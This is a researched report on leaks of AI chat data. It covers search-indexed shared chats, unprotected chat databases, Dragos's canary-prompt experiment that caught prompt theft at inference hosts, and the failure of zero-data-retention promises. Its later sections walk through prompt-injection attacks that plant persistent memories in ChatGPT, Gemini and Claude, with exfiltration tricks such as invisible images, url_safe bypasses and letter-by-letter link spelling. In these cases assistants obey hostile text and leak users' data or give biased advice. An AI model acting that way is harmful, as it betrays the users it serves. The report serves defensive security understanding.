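In 2025, Meta AI's app exposed people's conversations with the assistant in a public "discover" feed. According to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, the material included text, audio clips and images, which users seemed to have posted by accident in June. Horne (2026), in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, is more lenient towards Meta than towards some of its rivals because the app showed a disclaimer, which those users had ignored or misunderstood. Strangers who open the feed see the posts without having to search for them, so an accidental post is likely to reach readers sooner than a link shared by accident. Meta AI's shared chats also remained open to search engines in August 2025, according to a Business Insider report that Martin cited.

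A leak that came to light in November 2025 exposed ChatGPT prompts that users had not shared. Belanger (2025) reported in *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* that prompts had been appearing since September in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches led people to their pages. The entries, sometimes more than 300 characters long, contained only what users had typed, often about relationships or business problems, without the assistant's replies.

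Search Console shows site owners the queries that people or software submitted to Google and that matched their sites. The prompts must therefore have reached Google as searches. The users had not pressed a share button, and turning off their share links would not have prevented the exposure. Only owners of matching sites could see the prompts, and a person could be recognised only from details in the prompt itself.

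### What remains after the results disappear

A page removed from Google's results can stay online and still appear in other search engines. In 2026, Google stopped listing the Claude chats within days, and the BBC thought Anthropic had probably used Google's tools for site owners to remove them. Many of the links still worked when Nolan tried them, so anyone who had saved one could still read the chat. WIRED found that a search on Microsoft's Bing still returned "about 612 results" after the chats had disappeared from Google. Brave and DuckDuckGo had also listed the chats.

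Axios could still find artifacts in Google search results on the afternoon of 27 July, when the chats no longer appeared, and Mishcon de Reya could still bring up a list of artifacts on 19 August.

A user who wants to undo a share has to remove the link, the search listing and any copies separately. Turning off the link in Claude's settings disables it immediately, but an artifact published from the same chat has to be turned off separately. The listing takes longer to disappear because search engines drop dead pages when they next visit them. Anthropic points users to Google's tool for removing outdated content, which can speed this up. Site owners have stronger tools that users can't use themselves. Listings on other search engines have to be removed separately, as MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* noted in 2025.

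Lasting protection depends on crawlers being able to read the noindex instruction, which Anthropic states every shared chat page now carries. Anthropic does not mention robots.txt, and if the old block there is still in place, a crawler that obeys it will not see the instruction. According to the help page, a shared link leaves out attached files and later messages, but if Claude has drawn on a linked bank account, the figures it gave in the chat are visible to anyone who opens the link.

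Copies of shared chats are the hardest to remove. In August 2025, after Google had stopped listing ChatGPT's shared chats, julian-b asked the Internet Archive for all the share addresses it had recorded for six assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (julian-b, 2025) reports that the content behind 143,142 of them was still retrievable. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported a similar number using the same method. An archive keeps addresses as well as pages, so a chat that no search engine lists may still be easy to find while its link works.

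Researchers have since turned such lists into datasets. Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from the conversations they collected, and a language model to check the result, before publishing them. *sharetrawl* adds to their collection every week and held 244,484 conversations from nine services on 9 September 2026. Its maker warns that it contains personal information. Researchers must apply for access and promise not to identify anyone. It was downloaded 626 times in one month, according to the site that hosts it.

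Someone who finds their own chat in *sharetrawl* can ask for its removal by giving the share address. The maker then deletes the chat from the next weekly edition and from earlier versions, and people who downloaded the dataset have agreed to delete the chat when told to. The person must know that the dataset exists and still have the address, which many people will have lost by the time they switch off the link. The maker publishes a coded list of every address in the dataset, so a person who has kept the link can check it without downloading other people's chats.

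People had already saved and circulated many of the Claude chats by the time Google stopped listing them, according to the BBC report in Hiru News. Nobody can trace the private copies, and Anthropic tells users that switching off a link does not delete screenshots or archived copies.

### What a site-restricted search can count

Nearly all the published totals for these incidents come from site-restricted searches. Some are the estimates that the search engine displays above its results. Google's estimates for Grok differed by more than 70,000 from one day to the next, and it is hard to rely on them without knowing whether Google had begun removing pages. Other totals are counts made by paging through the results, such as the roughly 200 Claude chats from July 2026. These counts are more reliable, but they are minimums because they include only the results the engine displayed.

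The table roughly compares the number of chats that journalists found in Google, or that Google estimated, with the numbers that Yan and colleagues and *sharetrawl* collected.

| Service | Listed by Google | Found through the Internet Archive, to October 2025 | Found through many sources, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 4,500 (July 2025) | 102,740 | 114,198 |
| Grok | nearly 300,000 to over 370,000 (August 2025) | 14,415 | 80,297 |
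| Claude | just under 600 (September 2025) | 946 | 7,936 |

The larger dataset includes most of the smaller one's links, so the last two columns are not independent. Even so, they show that search counts can be far lower or higher than the number of chats collected. Fast Company's search found fewer than one in twenty of the ChatGPT chats later collected using addresses from the Internet Archive. For Grok, Google's estimate was several times larger than any collected dataset. Neither method samples shared chats at random, and *sharetrawl*'s maker points out that people choose to share chats that are interesting, funny or outrageous.

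A search also misses links that no engine has discovered, and after a cleanup it returns few results or none, even if the pages are still live. The results show how many pages were found, not how many people shared them, and one person may have shared dozens of chats. They also don't distinguish private conversations exposed by accident from those their authors meant to publish.

The people affected would care most about how many strangers opened their chat. Yan and colleagues studied five services and could get view counts only from Perplexity's shared pages. For the other four, the counts could come only from the providers' own records, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have not published any for the chats that search engines listed.

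## Exposed databases and an experiment with planted secrets

A share link exposes only the conversation someone created it for, but an open database can expose every conversation an app has stored, even if its users have never shared anything. Security researchers look for such databases by scanning the internet for servers that anyone can access without a password. Several of the databases they found contained AI chats.

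### Chat databases open to strangers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI assistant suddenly became one of the most popular in the world. The cloud security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's servers the public could reach and within minutes found a database that needed no password. It held more than a million log entries (records of server activity). Some contained users' messages in readable text, and others contained secret keys for DeepSeek's internal services. DeepSeek closed the database within an hour of Wiz's warning.

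The oldest entries dated from 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings, but the database may have been open for a shorter or longer time. Wiz suspected that others had found it too, because it was so easy to find. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many people the exposure affected, since one answer can produce many log entries and many entries contain no chat. Users could not see the logged copies of their messages, so someone who deleted a chat in the app could not have checked whether its text remained in a log.

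Many chat apps come from developers who have no models of their own and pay OpenAI, Google or another maker for each answer. One of the most popular is Chat and Ask AI, which offers several makers' models. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that a security researcher could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million of the app's users. The total is his estimate, since he downloaded only a sample. The app kept the messages in Firebase, a Google service that stores data for app developers. Firebase can check that a visitor has registered, but developers have to write the rules that limit each visitor to their own records. This app's rules let any registered visitor read everyone's records. Meta AI's image feature had lacked the same kind of check, although an attacker there needed a separate number for each item.

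302.ai also sells access to many companies' models. In October 2026, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, reported that it had left a database unprotected on the internet. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, gave a slightly lower total and reported that the files included business documents as well as private chats. Reportedly, more than 144,000 of the files were chat logs, less than 1% of the total, so the headline figure is a poor measure of how many conversations strangers could read.

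The largest reported exposure of messages from a workplace assistant involved Lilli, which the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. In early 2026, an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall broke into Lilli in under two hours and could reach 46.5 million chat messages. According to Rushali and Krishanu's *Top 10 AI Attacks That Shook Enterprises in the Last 12 Months*, the agent combined two weaknesses. One of Lilli's interfaces answered requests without a login, and it was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands inside ordinary input and the server runs them. The same database held the instructions that governed how Lilli answered, so an intruder could have rewritten them and changed the advice that some 40,000 consultants received.

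Rushali and Krishanu were writing for a company that sells security for AI agents. Their total counts the messages the agent could reach, which may be far more than it read. McKinsey said it had fixed the flaws and found no evidence that anyone had accessed client information.

Of these four companies, only DeepSeek makes the models behind its assistant. Four cases are too few to conclude that large model makers protect their databases better than small developers do, particularly as researchers mostly find the databases that are easiest to open. But someone whose app runs on another company's model depends on more companies. OpenAI's or Google's deletion promises apply only to the copy that company holds, and the app's developer keeps another copy under its own rules.

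### The companies behind an app

More companies may sit between the user and the model. A developer who wants to use an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) often rents it from a host, also called an inference provider, which runs models on its own machines and charges for each request. Gateways such as OpenRouter give developers a single connection to many hosts and choose a host for each request. Each of these companies can read the whole prompt and answer, but the user usually sees only the name of the app.

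A break-in at a host can therefore expose the data of people who have never heard of the host. In *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in November that a second security incident at the host Fireworks AI had exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking app.

NEAR AI (2026) published an account of an intrusion that same month. The intruder took over one of its servers through a flaw in SGLang, the free software that ran models on them. On 8 November, the intruder could have seen users' requests as that server processed them, including requests in a "confidential mode" meant to prevent this. The intruder then reached older systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users and the chat history of 18 AI agents. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened the conversations stored in its discontinued Private Chat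 service. The server held requests only while it answered them, so having no saved chat history would not have protected the people using it that day.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a scan that found 36,769 AI systems exposed to the internet, only 2% of which required a login. The scan is evidence of careless setup, but it does not count exposed conversations. The systems were not chat databases, and an open one may only let strangers run a model at its owner's expense.

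A scan also works only from the outside, so it can find a database with no password but not an intruder already copying traffic inside a host. To detect such intruders, the security company Dragos sent the hosts secrets that a thief would want to use.

### Two million prompts with bait

HD Moore, who created the widely used security testing tool Metasploit, is chief research officer at Dragos, a company that mainly protects industrial systems such as factories and power grids. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained web addresses, server names, passwords and keys to accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. All of these were canary tokens, unique fake secrets that alert their owner when anyone uses them. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

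Among other precautions to make its alerts trustworthy, the team put each secret in a single prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the team could then trace every use of a secret to the exact prompt, model, gateway and privacy setting. If a secret had gone to ten hosts, its use would have shown only that one of the ten had leaked it.

The AWS keys were real, but they opened empty accounts that recorded everything done in them, so the researchers could see when the thief logged in and what the thief tried next without putting any data at risk. Amazon would have rejected an invented key, and Dragos would have learned nothing. No legitimate system had a reason to use the keys.

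A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence than the use of a planted key, because software opens links automatically for many reasons, such as checking them for malware or fetching a page the user asked about. To use a key, somebody must pick it out of the prompt and then present it to Amazon.

Dragos also wanted to know which companies handled each prompt. Moore compared his method to traceroute, a standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through on the internet. His team used two techniques.

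- Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address and the time.
- Some requests contained deliberate small mistakes. When a host rejected one, each gateway on the way back wrapped the error message in its own, and the layers showed the researchers the chain of companies.

The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), one seller was also quietly adding about 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, to every prompt.

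### Intruders at three hosts

Attackers had stolen data from three hosts, which Dragos did not name. None of them knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July.

The largest breach involved about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, to one host, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request that Dragos sent in those periods, including some that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, since no host has confirmed the cause. An intruder could have produced the same pattern by reading the host's logs, if the host logged rejected requests.

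The thief tried some keys within hours. In the empty accounts, the thief looked for stored files, searched the places where AWS customers keep passwords and tried to switch on Amazon's AI models. The thief also tried to create new users, which would have preserved access after Dragos cancelled the keys. In all, the thief sent Amazon tens of thousands of requests. A programmer who had pasted a real key into a prompt might have had less than a day to notice and replace it.

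Secrets from two of the hosts appeared together on one rented server almost immediately, so a single attacker probably had access to both hosts. On 1 November, this attacker also began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, but only to check that the stolen keys still worked.

In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention (ZDR). Moore said a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. The hosts were also processing paying customers' requests at the time, and Dragos said the attackers had almost certainly copied those too. Nobody has published an estimate of how many were copied.

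### Thefts the bait would miss

Dragos could detect a theft only if the thief used something from the prompt. Someone who copied prompts to learn about a company's plans or a person's illness would have triggered no alert, so more than three hosts may have been breached. Wrongly identifying a host as breached is much less likely for the keys, because nobody could guess one and each existed in only one prompt.

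The experiment also can't show how likely an ordinary person's chat is to leak. In the late October periods, the attacker took everything Dragos sent to one host. Across the whole experiment, those 200 or so keys came from about one in every 10,000 prompts. Both figures depend on which services Dragos chose to test and how many prompts went to each, and real customers divide their traffic among hosts differently. Thieves who search stolen text for cloud keys may also have no use for most people's conversations, even if they have copied them.

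The three breaches were at hosting companies, not in the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consumer apps. Those apps mostly send conversations to servers run by or for the models' makers, so the findings don't show whether those apps are secure. The findings matter more for smaller chat apps, which may buy answers from the same hosts without their users knowing.

A canary also cannot identify a thief by name. The requests came from a rented server, but that does not show who rented it. Dragos sells security products and recommends that its readers plant their own canaries, so it benefits from the attention. However, some of the hosts' later statements support its findings.

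### Resellers who kept the prompts

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace for AI answers sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, who may be a private individual. Some sellers offered models at very low prices, used an ordinary logging feature to save the requests they received, and read them.

These sellers seemed to be people on home internet connections. They opened planted links in their browsers and tried planted passwords by hand. One, using a Mac on a home broadband line in France, tried to log in to the researchers' servers as administrator with passwords from two prompts, entering them one at a time. The same person then tried several of the AWS keys.

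One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a separate gateway that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling its customers. The gateway's operator told Dragos that it had stopped doing this. A developer who deliberately avoided the marketplace could therefore still have sent prompts to it.

Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Dragos* that, according to the researchers, some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A reseller who pays nothing for the models can undercut honest hosts and win more requests.

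### MiniMax and the links that opened days later

From July to October, a Chinese AI lab's systems also opened the planted links in over half the prompts Dragos sent to its models. They opened links from about two-thirds of requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the markings gave no visible protection. The same thing happened when prompts went to American hosts that resell the lab's models.

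Moore's article did not name the lab. Dragos later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which reported that the links were opened two to three days after the prompts arrived. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reported that OpenRouter's warning to its users gave a wider range of 40 to 130 hours. Either delay rules out the most innocent explanation, that the model opened a link to answer the prompt, and means that some system stored the address until then.

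*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net, 2026) summarises the notice in which MiniMax replied on 24 November. MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had recorded only web addresses and IP addresses. It also said it had switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored web addresses and found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

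This would explain the opened links, but not everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had given the company only the link's first eight characters, so Dragos concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

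A narrower explanation fits MiniMax's account. A security log of web addresses would also have contained the complete link, and an employee investigating the complaint could have found it by searching for the eight characters. In that case, the Feishu post proves that the company kept the link for more than three weeks, but not that it kept the rest of the prompt.

After the link-opening stopped on 22 October, someone using a different cloud service tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only in prompts sent to MiniMax's models. The log explains this less easily than the link-opening, because a system that checks links for malware has no obvious reason to copy a customer's code. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu post or the attempted downloads, The News International reported. Researchers also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with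 the planted addresses, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them.

A large American provider, like one Chinese company, kept addresses for a long time. It was still returning to a planted link more than two months after Dragos had sent a single request to its search service. A search service has good reason to open a link once, but not to keep opening it for two months.

### What the hosts disclosed

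On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts from its platform and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is a host's entry point for a particular model, so one host may have many. Some of the 125 belonged to hosts that the researchers had flagged, but OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution, so the total is not a count of endpoints where hosts had broken their promises. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers and said the tests had shown no breach of its own systems.

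OpenRouter did not name the three hosts it removed. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether those were the three hosts that attackers had breached. OpenRouter does link to notices from three hosts, and the table also includes MiniMax's explanation.

| Company | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A credential published by mistake let an outsider download stored samples of prompts | Requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
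| Phala | An intruder took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests while it processed them | Requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent requests on to MiniMax's own service | Some MiniMax requests, no dates given |
| MiniMax | Security monitoring stored and opened web addresses | Some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests |

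Together AI's case is the best outside support for the experiment. Together AI's *Security event* told customers that an incident had affected a subset of their prompts. The company had collected prompt samples for testing and kept them in a private store on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and share models and data. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent then put a credential for that store into a public project's code. An outsider used the credential to download the samples and tested secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

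Faisal notes that five of the stolen credentials were decoys planted by security researchers, so the host's own records confirm that a thief took this kind of bait. The July dates also fit Dragos's earliest breach, and Phala's dates cover the late October periods of the largest breach. Together AI and Phala may well be two of the three unnamed hosts, but the matching dates alone don't prove it.

Novita's notice helps explain how MiniMax's systems could open links from prompts that developers had sent to other companies. Some requests from customers who thought Novita was running a MiniMax model on its own machines went to MiniMax instead. Novita said third parties might have read or stored the contents.

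Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told customers who had used three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed, search their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links, and cancel whatever had leaked. These precautions go further than necessary if, as MiniMax said, it had recorded only addresses.

### How requests marked ZDR leaked anyway

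OpenRouter had treated zero data retention (ZDR) as a property of a host's endpoint and used it to decide where to send each request. A host could therefore break the ZDR promise by storing data, even if OpenRouter stored none.

An intruder who copies requests as they arrive gets the data before the host can delete it. If Dragos is right about the largest breach, the host could have kept its promise and still lost the data. ZDR limits only what a later intruder can find. KBY Technologies draws the same conclusion from the rejected requests.

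MiniMax's case depends on what counts as data. Its security logs kept only part of each prompt, but a web address can contain private information or grant access by itself, as every share link does. A company could honestly believe it was not keeping prompts while keeping their most sensitive line. Dragos's tests could detect this kind of retention because the team had put a unique address in each prompt, but they could not have shown whether a host was keeping the other sentences.

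Dragos observed that a privacy flag also binds only the first company to receive a request, which may then pass through several more. The gateway that forwarded traffic to a marketplace and the routing error at Novita both sent prompts to companies the customer had not chosen. Moore wrote that, in practice, companies kept flagged prompts and passed them on.

Together AI had deliberately collected its leaked samples for testing. It has not been publicly established that any came from customers who had asked for ZDR. Cornelißen reports that after the leak, Together AI made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents. Before that, customers had to know to ask for ZDR to keep their data from being stored.

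Similarly, OpenRouter's standard setting allows hosts that may store data unless a developer changes it, according to anoni.net. A separate account setting excludes hosts that train models on customers' prompts, but not hosts that only store them. Someone who switched off training might reasonably have thought that their prompts would not be stored.

OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests continuously and to check whether hosts forward requests to third parties. Hosts that lost ZDR status will have to provide assurances and pass validation to regain it. The canary tests will find some hosts that break their promises, but like Dragos's experiment, they will miss any host or intruder that stores prompts without using their contents. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three hosts it removed, and said that not all the affected hosts had published notices.

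## Attacks on memory shown against live assistants

The thieves whom Dragos caught copied prompts from hosting companies' machines. An attacker can also reach a user's data without breaking into any server, by using prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the assistant will read. If the planted text gets the assistant to save a note in its memory, the attack can continue in later conversations. Security researchers have shown versions of this attack on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude since 2024.

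Each demonstration shows that an attack worked on the day of the test, but not how often criminals use it or whether it still works, since companies often change their products in response.

### From one hostile page to a lasting note

The attack usually takes five steps.

1. The user asks the assistant to handle something that an outsider wrote, such as a web page, a shared file or an email.
2. The text contains a prompt injection, and the model obeys the instructions in it.
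3. The instructions tell the assistant to save a memory, and it does so with the same tool it uses when the user asks it to remember something.
4. When the user starts another conversation, the software loads the saved memories into it.
5. The model acts on the planted note by sending data to the attacker or by changing its answers.

An ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, as the security company Forcepoint pointed out in research that ITPro covered in August 2026. After step 3, the attacker no longer needs the hostile page, because the instruction is in the user's account and the software gives it to the model in every new conversation, whatever the subject.

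Deleting the conversation in which the assistant read the page may not remove the planted note. Users have to delete a saved ChatGPT memory itself, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Masterhacks. They first have to notice the planted note among their real ones.

Attackers also need a way to send the data to themselves. For a long time they usually used an image, which can be invisible. When an answer includes an image from the web, the app fetches it from the server named in the image's address. If the attacker's instructions make the assistant put part of the conversation into an address on the attacker's server, the app sends that text to the attacker when it requests the image.

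### ChatGPT's Mac app, 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image route to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe that determines whether ChatGPT may display a link or an image. The check ran in the app on the user's device, and at first only the web version had it, so the iPhone app remained open to the attack. OpenAI released its Mac and Android apps in 2024 with the same gap.

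In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could write false memories into ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. A month later, he sent a demonstration, which he called SpAIware, that combined the two faults. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a user of the Mac app has ChatGPT read a web page, which plants a memory telling ChatGPT to add an invisible image to its answers. From then on, the attacker's server receives everything the user and ChatGPT write, including in new conversations.

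OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024 by blocking the route that sent data out. Rehberger wrote that a website or document could still store any memory its author chose.

### A delayed note in Gemini, 2025

Google had protected Gemini's memory differently. Gemini generally does not use sensitive tools while it processes outside material, and the tool that saves memories seemed to be one of them. Rehberger got round this by delaying the save until the user's next message.

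Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Text in the document made Gemini end the summary with a friendly question and an instruction to save certain facts if the user gave a common one-word reply. When Rehberger replied, Gemini treated the save as his own request and recorded in its memory that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

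No data left the account in this demonstration. Techzine reported that Google had responded to earlier thefts of Gemini data by restricting how Gemini displayed links, and that it did nothing more about the underlying technique once there was no known way to extract data. Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the delaying trick. Google rated the memory attack low in both likelihood and impact, and left open whether it would fix it.

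### Through ChatGPT's search, 2025

OpenAI also tried to keep malicious web pages from reaching private data. When ChatGPT opens a page, a second, less capable model called SearchGPT reads it. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories or conversation, so instructions on the page should not be able to make it reveal them.

Tenable, which sells tools for finding security weaknesses, showed in *HackedGPT* (November 2025) that a hostile page could make SearchGPT end its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. ChatGPT reads the whole conversation before each answer, so it read those instructions in what looked like its own earlier reply and followed them. The instructions could make ChatGPT save a memory, and a display bug let Tenable hide them from the user.

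An attacker could plant the first hostile text in the comments under someone else's blog post. Tenable also set up a humorous website about its own team, under the name LLM Ninjas, and served the hostile text only to SearchGPT, so the site looked normal to everyone else. A user who asked ChatGPT about the team was compromised without choosing to visit any site.

To send the stolen data out, Tenable had to get past url_safe, which always approved addresses at bing.com. Microsoft's Bing search engine gives every site it lists a bing.com address that forwards visitors to the site. Those addresses can't be changed to carry extra data, so Tenable got Bing to list one page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by loading the matching pages in order. With a planted memory, ChatGPT would do this in every answer.

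Tenable had told OpenAI about the bypass in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists no fix. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, also from Tenable, lists six requests for a status update on the planted memories between January and March 2025, but no reply or fix. By November, Tenable said it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven weaknesses it had found, and that several attacks still worked with GPT-5, then the newest model. Its GPT-5 examples covered phishing, blog comments and search. The example with a planted memory used the older GPT-4o, so the work does not show whether a planted memory could still leak data in every answer with GPT-5.

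### A forged request to ChatGPT, 2025

In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX described an attack that writes hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory using cross-site request forgery, an old web attack. A logged-in user clicks a malicious link, and the page that opens makes the browser send a request to ChatGPT. The browser automatically attaches the user's login, so ChatGPT accepts the request as the user's own. The attack does not require the model to read a hostile text or save anything itself.

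In LayerX's example, the user later asked ChatGPT to write a program, and the code it produced also fetched code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT included a warning that was easy to miss. The planted note applied on every device and browser where the user logged in to the account, so a user attacked at home could receive the altered code at work.

LayerX considered users of Atlas, OpenAI's browser, most at risk because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default. In LayerX's tests, Atlas also stopped only 6 of 103 malicious pages (about 6%), while Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%. These figures measure how easily a user might reach a malicious page. LayerX did not publish how often the memory attack itself succeeded.

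LayerX withheld the technical details to prevent copying and published neither a reply from OpenAI nor a fix date, so outsiders can check less of its work than of Rehberger's or Tenable's. Days earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that OpenAI's defences for Atlas included a mode in which ChatGPT acts without the user's account credentials and another that keeps users alert while it works on sensitive sites. Both modes cover what ChatGPT does when it operates the browser, but in LayerX's attack the hostile page sent the request itself.

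### ZombieAgent, 2026

By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had added two rules to stop planted memories from leaking data. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat after using a connector, and could not open an attacker's web address that came from memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in early 2026, showed that the first rule still let ChatGPT read its memory first and use a connector afterwards.

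The attack began when a user gave ChatGPT a file the attacker had prepared. The file planted two rules in ChatGPT's memory. One was to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The other was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The email supplied the web addresses that ChatGPT could not take from memory.

OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding text to a web address, so Radware's email listed a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. It opened them from OpenAI's servers before the user saw an answer, so nothing on the user's screen could reveal the theft in time.

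Unlike SpAIware, this attack would have stopped working if the user had deleted the email that the planted rule told ChatGPT to open. An attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email. Radware also changed the medical history stored in a user's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice and did not require a way to send data out.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware told Bugcrowd that an improved version succeeded every time but did not publish the number of attempts.

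### Claude, 2026

In July 2026, Paul stole information from Claude's memory without planting anything in it (*The Memory Heist*, 2026). The attack relied on Claude's access to its daily summary of the user and to the chat history. Claude could also open web pages, but Anthropic limited it to addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned or that appeared as links on a page Claude had already opened.

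Paul first asked Claude to put his name into an address on his server, but the restriction blocked it. He then built a site where each page had a link for every letter, leading to another page. Claude could spell a word by following the links, and Paul's server logged each step. Because Paul could create any link on his own site, every click was within Anthropic's rules.

Simple instructions to reveal the user's details did not work reliably, so Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a fake security check from Cloudflare, a company that screens visitors to many websites. The check told AI assistants to identify the person they were working for. Claude gave away Paul's name, employer and home town. A home town is a common answer to security questions. The finished conversation looked harmless.

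Willison (2026), who had admired Anthropic's restriction, called Paul's discovery a hole in its design. Anthropic had fixed the problem by 16 July, a week after Paul published, according to *« Les gens leur confient tout », on décortique la faille qui faisait fuiter* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The attack did not persist beyond the conversation, but one conversation was enough to steal facts the summary had gathered from many chats. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in ten days that month, using methods that included poisoned memory.

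Cisco researchers also planted instructions in the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which then recommended insecure practices as if they were good ones. From version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that carry the most authority with the model. Cisco said this significantly reduced the problem. This fix weakens a planted note after it has been saved, while most of the others only block a way for data to leave.

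### Links that ask to be remembered

Researchers staged all of the attacks above. Microsoft (2026) found memory poisoning in actual use, by companies that wanted assistants to recommend them.

Most major assistants accept links that open a new chat with a prefilled prompt. ChatGPT used to submit the prompt as soon as the page loaded, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). OpenAI announced a fix in April 2025, but Tenable found in May that the problem remained. In July, OpenAI added a protection that takes into account which site the user came from.

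Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The links typically sat behind a button offering to summarise an article with AI. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Free software lets any website add such a button.

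In a demonstration, Microsoft clicked a button for an invented productivity site. The assistant's memory then listed the site as the user's preferred source for productivity advice, according to The Decoder.

These companies don't receive any of the user's data. They benefit when the assistant later recommends them, so blocking images or suspicious links that could carry data out doesn't stop them. The note may also be harder to spot than an instruction to steal data, since it reads like an ordinary preference. The harm is biased advice, which could be serious because several of the prompts came from health and finance sites. The financial ruin and child safety failures in Microsoft's article are hypothetical.

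Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It noted that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred when it tested again. The count also does not rule out attacks on memory by thieves. Microsoft was looking at links, and its published search terms are words such as "remember" and "trusted source", so it would have missed a hostile instruction inside a shared document.

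Attackers can also use links with a filled-in prompt to steal data. CPO Magazine described a 2026 demonstration in which a doctored search result opened Claude with an invisible instruction in the prompt, and data then leaked through a weakness in Claude's API. Anthropic fixed the flaw that allowed the invisible instruction before the researchers published their findings, but was still working on the API weakness and on the redirect that made the search result look genuine.

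### How the companies rated the attacks

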